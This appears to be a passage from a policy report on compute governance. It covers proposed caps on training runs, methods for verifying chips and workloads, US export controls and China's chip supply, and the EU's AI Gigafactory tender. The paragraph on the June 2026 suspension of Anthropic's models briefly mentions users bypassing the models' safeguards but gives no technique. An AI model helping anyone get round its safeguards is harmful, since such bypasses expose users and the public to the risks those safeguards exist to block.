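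The limits on speed are stricter than they look. At 16-bit precision, 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 100,000 H100s, and 10^19 takes about 10,000. If the limits applied to whole sites, the five largest known data centres would all exceed the higher one, Colossus 2 by a factor of 15. A planned EU Gigafactory would exceed the lower one by a factor of at least seven.

At 40% utilisation, a cluster at Aguirre's speed limit could do about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months, so Aguirre's two ceilings nearly coincide. A cluster at Miotti's limit could do only a tenth of that and would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would be the ceiling. The speed limit would also give other countries time to react, because a government that abandoned the agreement would first have to build a bigger cluster.

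Capping training runs at any of these figures would not stop AI capability from improving, because better methods get more out of each FLOP every year. These methods can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

They would therefore also ban research into better ways of training general models. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is the most drastic part of the plan, but without it a limit on training runs would only slow progress.

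### An inspection agency and a chip treaty

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, begins with a licensing system that would let frontier training continue. At first, developers would have to notify their government of a large run. Later, they would have to submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. Regulators could eventually refuse permission, as they can for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

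An International AI Agency would then align national rules. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards for nuclear sites, inspects them and promotes peaceful uses. The AI agency would begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with what they actually did. It would then test remote monitoring, followed by audits inside data centres. The IAEA's rules also started small, covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

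The third part is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulatory system. This would give governments a reason to join, which most of the other proposals lack, but only while nobody outside the agreement can supply comparable chips.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments don't agree about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence about it, though Al Ramiah and colleagues expect less of such tests. Critics also say that software is intangible, to which Belfield replies, convincingly, that frontier training needs enormous physical plants. Their last objection is that the IAEA has failed, but Belfield says that most assessments judge it a success.

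The IAEA's record is mixed. It missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s, partly because it concentrated on inspecting individual facilities, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. It later began to weigh everything known about a country's nuclear capabilities. An AI agency that visited only the data centres it had been told about could likewise miss secret ones.

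### What inspectors could use

All of these plans depend on outsiders being able to see and count large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into finding the chips that already exist, keeping track of new ones, and checking what the known chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy from April 2026, rates the available methods by how ready they are, with "near-term" meaning that a method still needs engineering but no new research.

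| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and satellite images | A large computing site exists | Deployable now, for coarse detection |
| Chip registry | Who should hold each chip | Near-term |
| Cloud billing records | How much compute a customer rented | Deployable now |
| Know-your-customer checks | Who the customer is | Near-term |
| On-site inspection | The declared chips are there | Deployable now |
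| Chip location checks | A chip is roughly where it should be | Near-term, in software |
| Hardware that attests to its workload | What a chip has computed | Needs research |

The verification methods that are ready to use show where chips are and who uses them. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors also need to know what the chips have computed, and the methods for checking that are the least mature.

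### Finding the buildings

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in the sample. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container.

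Electricity records have similar limits. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw that much. The United States alone had 137 large cryptocurrency mining sites at one count. A computing site that draws 100 kilowatts does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

What this means for a ceiling depends on how quickly a site of each size could reach it. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the times are roughly these:

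| Site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellites are almost enough to check a ceiling of 10^27, because a site too small for them to detect would need most of a decade to reach it. They are little help with a ceiling of 10^24, which a site with 1,000 H100s could pass in a month. To address this, Scher and colleagues would move every group of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities, but inspectors would first have to find all of these groups.

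These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined government might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. A site of 100,000 could exceed even the highest ceiling in under a year. They warn that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

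Sales records narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, still enough for roughly ten sites with 100,000 chips each.

### Counting chips and checking customers

A chip registry gives every new chip an identifier at the factory and records each sale and move until the chip is destroyed. This is practical because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. The registry doesn't cover chips already sold unless their owners declare them. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, although some people expect new production to make the old stock irrelevant.

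A registry also needs checking. Avellar and Grunewald suggest random recalls, in which an official picks some serial numbers and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The disruption should be manageable because data centres already replace faulty chips all the time. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about nine in every 2,000 needed replacement each year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise fake chips.

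Before a sale, chip exporters can run a thorough know-your-customer check, in which they collect the buyer's legal name, owners, directors and intended use and compare them with official lists of restricted companies. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as moderately effective, since a capable adversary can hide behind other companies. They have less confidence in comparing a buyer's stated purpose with its normal business, because a well-chosen front company would pass. Cloud providers can ask similar questions of customers who rent chips, but a customer refused by one provider can turn to others, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

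Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much compute each cloud customer has used, with reports twice a year. The cloud provider would check its estimates against the hours it billed. Each provider can see only the compute a customer uses on its own systems, so providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

The United States moved in this direction in November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips for any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. That is about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together.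 BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the aim is to stop companies getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

In practice, an operator near the limit now has to find out where its customers' ultimate owners are based. This is close to a compulsory know-your-customer check, but it concerns nationality and does not cover what the customer trains. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would go less far, letting providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

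### Inside the data centre

On-site inspection is the oldest of these methods and needs no new technology. Inspectors compare serial numbers with the records and photograph what they find. They should also check that the machines work, because in a 2026 smuggling case American prosecutors alleged that the defendants had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. Inspection takes a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for high-risk sites.

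Video is cheaper. Staff can carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them to go and hold up a code to prove that the picture is live. The obvious weakness is that the video could be AI-generated. Fixed cameras help if each is in view of another, which would record anyone who tampered with it.

A location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, and only that chip holds the key needed to answer it. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary network detours also cause delay. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or switched off, and it depends on keeping the servers secure.

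Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the higher annual figure is only about the price of 400 H100s. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks for exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. Location checking is the most promising of the new methods for its price, but a chip in a permitted location may still be used for a prohibited purpose.

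Working out what a chip is doing is much harder. Software using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody in those tests was trying to disguise their work. Even 95% may be too low. If one in a hundred large computing jobs broke the rules, then out of 10,000 jobs the software would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six alarms would be false.

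Researchers are looking for better evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment on one chip, an Nvidia H200. It uses measurements of the electric current feeding the chip, including during periods of training hidden within declared inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a system, so far only a design, for recording evidence of all the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world. An inspector could later use the record to check whether the declared work took place.

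The most ambitious idea is to build the checks into the hardware. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through software. The H100 also has a sealed area that can produce a signed statement of what ran there. This works for one chip at a time, and a frontier training run uses many thousands, but Nvidia plans to extend it. Other designs would add a guard processor, housed in a tamper-proof case, to monitor all data entering or leaving the chip.

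A developer could also save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether they got the same result.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips with it to be in use. A programme that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Until then, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips and switching off any hardware the inspectors can't check.

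The hardware wouldn't have to be unbreakable. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so on thousands of chips would be very expensive. The taxonomy argues for the standard nuclear inspectors use, which requires tampering to leave traces that someone can find later.

### Training across many sites

Another objection is that developers may learn to train large models across many sites, each too small to attract attention. Rahman considers chip tracking one of the best responses, because such training is less efficient and needs more chips in total. A registry covering most of the world's chips would show if a large number had gone missing. Location checks would also help, since it would be a warning sign if many chips stopped responding at once.

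Rahman would combine tracking with whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections, financial investigations and ordinary intelligence work. Owners would have to register equipment above set thresholds for memory as well as speed. Rahman expects little from limiting internet bandwidth or monitoring traffic.

Rahman thinks governments could monitor such training again with all of these measures in place. That is plausible, but nobody has tried the measures together. A government that had to account for small groups of chips would also have to deal with far more harmless owners.

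### The case against a ceiling

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their treaty. The world would give up some of the benefits of better AI, industry and investors would lose money, inspections might expose secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. They also admit that governments could abuse the monitoring, so the safeguards discussed earlier would matter even more here than under a reporting rule.

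The lost benefits are hard to estimate, because they would come from models that nobody trained. The draft treaty preserves most of what people already get from AI by keeping existing models available and exempting specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But people would miss out on what a better general model might do for medicine or science, and the halt could last for decades, according to the proposal.

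The comparison with a 10% chance of extinction also overstates what a halt would achieve, because a halt would remove only part of that risk. If secret projects and better algorithms still left a 7% chance, the halt would have reduced the risk by three percentage points. That would still justify enormous costs for anyone who accepts the estimates. Someone who thinks the estimates have no basis will see only the costs, and no available evidence can settle the disagreement.

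States that refuse to join are a more practical problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Each year of restraint would therefore increase the reward for staying outside. Scher and colleagues would respond with export controls and sanctions and, as a last resort, other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project. Opponents can fairly object that such action against a state with a capable army might start a war. A licensing system that lets approved runs continue is less exposed to the problem of states staying outside, as long as approvals are quick.

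The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have only begun to talk, and the agreements described here do not limit training. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also started a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

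### What a trial would have to show

Governments could test verification long before they agreed on a ceiling. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with export controls, because the checks are similar and would be useful even if no treaty followed. Belfield's trial audits would be another way to test it. The results would mean little unless the inspectors and their hosts came from countries that don't trust each other.

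Counting chips would be the easiest part. If inspectors picked 300 chips at random from a site with 100,000 and found them all, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% were missing. But that 1% is 1,000 chips, which could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a month, though they would need 79 years to reach 10^27. A sample of 300 would therefore be large enough to check the higher ceiling but far too small for the lower one.

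The hosts should also carry out some forbidden training runs without telling the inspectors when or where. The trial would measure how many of these runs the inspectors caught, how many permitted jobs they wrongly flagged and how long they took. Speed matters because a site like Colossus 2 could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days, so an inspector who needed a month to analyse the records would be too late.

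To test the search for hidden sites, the organisers could assign a region to a separate team and see which data centres it found there without help, and how small a site it could detect. The hosts would meanwhile check whether the inspectors had learned more about their models than they needed to, because no government would join the actual scheme if a company lost its training methods to a rival in the trial.

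## Export controls on AI chips as a source of leverage

No government has agreed to a ceiling on training runs, but since October 2022 the United States has been deciding who may buy the best AI chips. No other policy has used chips as leverage so fully. The export controls mainly target China, and they work because the chip supply chain depends on so few suppliers.

### The case for withholding chips

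*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the export controls are about advanced AI and have little to do with protecting the American chip industry. On this view, nobody can build advanced AI without enormous amounts of compute, so a country that is short of chips will also be short of frontier models.

Another argument for the controls is that China needs chips to run its models, even if they are as good as American ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, but held that the United States would keep its advantage because it owned far more chips. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that the United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, so it could run about seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model.

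Supporters also see chips as a bargaining tool, since a seller who can refuse a sale can set conditions on it. American officials have offered easier licensing to foreign data centres that meet security requirements. So far, though, the United States has used its leverage against a rival and hardly at all for AI safety. The conditions in its chip rules cover who uses the chips and how well the owner guards them. They don't require buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, whereas Belfield's proposed chip agreement might.

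### How a control works

Suppose a data-centre operator in Malaysia orders 5,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory.

BIS, the export-control bureau, first looks at the chip's total processing performance. For the H200, that is 1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 bits, or about 15,800. This is above the main limit of 4,800, so the H200 is controlled.

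An AI chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan may never pass through the United States, but American law can still cover it under the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that depends on American equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. Without it, a Taiwanese or Korean manufacturer could supply China with chips that an American company could not.

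BIS then considers where the chips are going and who owns the buyer. Since November 2026, exporting them to Malaysia has required a licence unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American. Sales to a buyer with a Chinese parent require a licence wherever the buyer is located.

The last test is how the chips will be used. If the operator plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, it also needs a licence for that, because their combined score of 15.8 million is above the limit of 12 million. Morrison Foerster point out that this requirement still applies if the operator changes its plans after delivery, or if the American chips are built into a larger foreign-made machine.

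Chips that require a licence can still be exported if BIS grants one. It reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which in practice is close to a ban. A president can therefore change the policy a great deal without changing which chips are on the list.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

The first controls covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). But a chip was controlled only if it was both fast and had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

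The October 2023 rule closed the gap by dropping the test for links between chips. It also introduced the licence requirement for foreign branches of Chinese companies. Nvidia responded with a much slower chip, the H20. In December 2024, BIS extended its reach over foreign-made goods and added high-bandwidth memory to the list. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

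The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was far more ambitious because it set up licensing for the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy most chips freely, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none, and the rest could buy limited quantities. Ten EU members were among the close allies, while the other 17, including Poland, faced the quantity limits. The rule also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which made it the only export control based on a training-compute threshold.

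Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed on the books for another 18 months, although many people, including The Future Society, have described the announcement as its repeal. Keeping the rule without enforcing it left exporters unsure which parts still applied, and in May 2026 BIS had to remind them that the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had never lapsed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

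The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) softened policy towards China by moving the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sales to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The buyer must screen remote users, and an American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export. The change applies only to chips bound for China or Macau, so a Chinese company may have a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for its branch in Singapore, where the presumption of denial remains.

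The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. If he did, it had little visible effect at first. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

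None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use of chips if that use could seriously threaten American security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it appears to have stayed.

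In November, BIS acted without the new law and regulated the supply of chips to data centres that rent them to Chinese companies. The same rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considers the risk of diversion in those five countries higher than normal, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

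The rule is weaker against data centre operators that already have all the chips they need. Operators with large Chinese customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat mainly to companies that want to buy more chips from Nvidia. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis for acting against both kinds of operator.

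| Measure | What it does | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 and 2023 rules | Require licences for advanced chips for China and Chinese-owned companies | In force, with amendments |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Set worldwide chip limits and controlled model weights | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly removed November 2026 |
| H200 policy, January 2026 | Allows case-by-case sales to China | In force, with few exports by July |
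| Remote Access Security Act | Would extend licensing to remote use | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Restricts chips for data centres with large Chinese customers | In force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

### When the controlled item is a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They were Anthropic's most capable models, and the company had released them days earlier. In a letter, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access, including that of foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign nationals from other users, so it switched off both models for all customers.

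The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the technique Anthropic had seen was narrow and revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

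The legal basis was doubtful. BIS often tells a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence, and it has used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Just Security suggests that it relied on the same power here. But Lawfare says it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export at all, since the model stays where it is. The only category on the export control list written for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS wasn't enforcing.

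The ban lasted 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic committed to giving federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to working with other companies on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. These commitments are closer to safety conditions than anything in the chip rules. Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

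R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can only work where there is something physical to track, such as equipment with serial numbers. That is right about published weights, which nobody can recall, but less convincing about a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 in the afternoon and both models were off by midnight, whereas a chip that has already reached a foreign buyer normally keeps working whatever Washington decides. However, the government couldn't target particular users, because Anthropic had hundreds of millions of them and did not know their nationalities. A chip seller deals with a limited number of large buyers and can investigate each one.

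A foreign customer is more vulnerable when it depends on a hosted model than when it depends on imported chips, because losing the model does harm the same day, while losing access to new chips does harm over months and years.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

China is short of chips, but power and buildings do not seem to be holding it back. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China's data centres have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity for all purposes, against 56 in the United States. That is over two-fifths of the US capacity, yet China has only about a seventh as much AI compute.

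Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to export controls and expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for Horinger's capacity, 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of power for computing. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2.

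Huawei cannot easily make up the difference with volume. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), it will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

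Despite the controls, the best Chinese models, many of them with open weights, are only months behind the best American ones. Critics take this as proof that the controls have failed. Supporters answer that Chinese companies caught up by renting or smuggling American chips, and that the remedy is better enforcement.

The supporters have a point about renting. Chinese companies can remotely use foreign chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s this year, and that may rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. A million H100s is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. The forecast dates from October, before the remote-access rule.

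Smuggling is harder to measure. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about a kilowatt per chip, that would be some 1.5 million H100s. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's customs-based estimate that China has about a tenth of the compute added since 2022. A tenth of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025 is also 1.5 million, but this 1.5 million has to include legal imports and Huawei's own chips. Either many smuggled chips arrived in 2026 or one of the estimates is very inaccurate.

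Individual cases of suspected diversion can be large. Megaspeed, a company at the centre of an investigation in Singapore, reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. American lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the matter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips, by contrast, suggests that Chinese developers can increasingly do without Nvidia. The company reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). By Huawei's published ratings, each chip has about half the performance of an H100, so the whole order would provide roughly as much computing power as Horinger. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Huawei chips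 already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models.

But that is inference, which is easier than training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, the controls can no longer prevent large training runs in China, though they can still make them slower and more expensive.

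Both sides read too much into the short lag between models. A large gap in compute produces only a short delay when everything is growing fast. Suppose that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. The leader's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a follower with the same methods and the same growth is behind by:

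years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(15)

| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's delay |
|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 6 months |
| 7 times | 9 months |
| 14 times | 12 months |
| 25 times | 14 months |

A delay of some months is therefore roughly what a sevenfold gap in compute should produce, and it does not show that chips have stopped mattering. It is not much of a success for the controls either, because doubling the gap adds only about three months. The calculation is crude, because national totals are a poor guide to the largest single training run, and a Chinese company that distils American models could be less far behind than its compute implies. But it suggests that even successful controls delay capability by months, while they reduce the number of copies of a model China can run in proportion to the shortage.

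### Rival supply chains and worried allies

The usual objection to export controls is that they push the target country to become self-sufficient. China's industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years, according to Hart. That capacity would equal between 5 and 10 million H100s, depending on the number format. Hart also reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist, which may help explain why so few H200s had gone to China by July. If China no longer wants the controls lifted, offering to lift them provides much less leverage in negotiations.

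Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and that Huawei's problem is production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the shortage will get worse as demand grows, and warns that 3 million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that Huawei could multiply its output a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's. That claim goes too far, because if Huawei now produces a twenty-fifth of what Nvidia does, a hundredfold increase would take it to four times Nvidia's present output.

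The two kinds of export control probably affect Huawei differently. Withholding finished chips sends it customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while withholding chipmaking machines and memory limits how many of those customers it can supply. As long as the controls on machines and memory hold, the chip controls do little to speed Huawei up. If China learned to make the machines and the memory, American policy would have given Huawei a protected home market just as it became able to supply it.

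The chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States, so the controls depend on allies' cooperation, and Washington has given those allies reasons to worry. The AI Diffusion Rule divided EU member states into two groups, and the June directive cut off friendly countries along with hostile ones. The Future Society notes that nothing guarantees Europe a place on the trusted side, and European governments have begun to look for compute of their own. The November rule is arguably better aimed, since it names five countries and a specific kind of customer. But AIAIAI.FYI reports that, by SemiAnalysis's count, the rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in cloud business, and much of that cost presumably falls on companies outside both the United States and China.

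The leverage works only because allies have few alternatives to Nvidia for now. A threat against them is therefore likely to succeed once or twice, but each threat is also likely to make them look for other suppliers.

### Telling a slowdown from a higher bill

The deadline of 17 February 2027 is the best test so far. If data-centre operators comply, Chinese developers will lose many of their large blocks of rented chips at about the same time. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models in China and run them abroad. That would fit the rule, because inference is easier than training to spread over many small blocks.

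Researchers should track the largest Chinese training runs for a year or two. If those runs keep growing about as fast as American ones, on less efficient chips and with bigger electricity bills, the controls are only raising the cost of training. If they stop growing while American runs keep growing, the controls are slowing frontier development. This comparison requires developers to disclose how much compute they used and on which chips, which few do.

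Prices would also help show how the controls work. If a Chinese company can rent an H100 for 30% more than an American company pays, the controls act like a tax that a rich company will pay. The controls limit a company's computing power if it cannot get 50,000 H100s together at any price.

Model scores are a poorer guide, because doubling the compute gap would change the lag between Chinese and American models by about three months, and the timing of a few releases could hide that. Evaluators would at least need new tasks that Chinese developers could not have covered by training on the outputs of American models.

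The US government could also make the test uninformative by licensing 3 million H200s for China. These would replace this year's rented chips three times over, making it impossible to isolate the effect of the remote-access rule.

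## The EU's AI Gigafactories and the conditions attached to them

The AI Gigafactories are meant to get large numbers of the best AI chips installed in Europe, although European governments can do little about who designs them. They are very large data centres that private companies would build and run, with public bodies among their first customers. The plan is mainly industrial policy, but it also amounts to compute governance because it sets rules on who may control the sites and who may use them.

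### From four sites to seven

The European Commission announced plans for four sites in February 2025 and raised the number to as many as five that April. The number rose again, to seven, after companies showed strong interest in a preliminary round, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

The legal basis for the Gigafactories is Council Regulation 2026/150 of January 2026. It made an existing body responsible for them, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. A Gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful of the EU's "AI Factories", which are smaller public computing centres. The most powerful AI Factory is Jupiter in Germany, with the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. EuroHPC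 JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) therefore set the minimum at 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 100,000 for a large one.

According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the regulation let governments support a site either by funding its construction directly or by promising to buy compute time once it was running. Guidance from EuroHPC JU that was still online in June 2026 would have let each consortium choose between the two. The tender that opened on 30 July removed that choice. Public money now comes only as payment for compute time, starting when a site opens and continuing for five years.

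| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

A consortium may split a Gigafactory across several sites, even in different countries, but one site must eventually have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents.

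Bids for both medium and large sites were originally due on 12 November. The deadline for large sites later moved to 3 December. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for medium sites to February, so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit the money. A bid is eligible only if the host country has promised its share in writing. Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* lists 18 member states that had signed up to co-fund the sites, not including the Netherlands, Belgium or Austria.

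The Joint Undertaking treats bids as confidential, and no list of bidders for the large sites appears to have been published by 5 December. Polarise, a cloud company in Düsseldorf, announced in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium, according to APA-OTS's *Polarise plant Teilnahme an EU-Ausschreibung für die Errichtung europäischer KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). The announcement does not show that Polarise submitted a bid.

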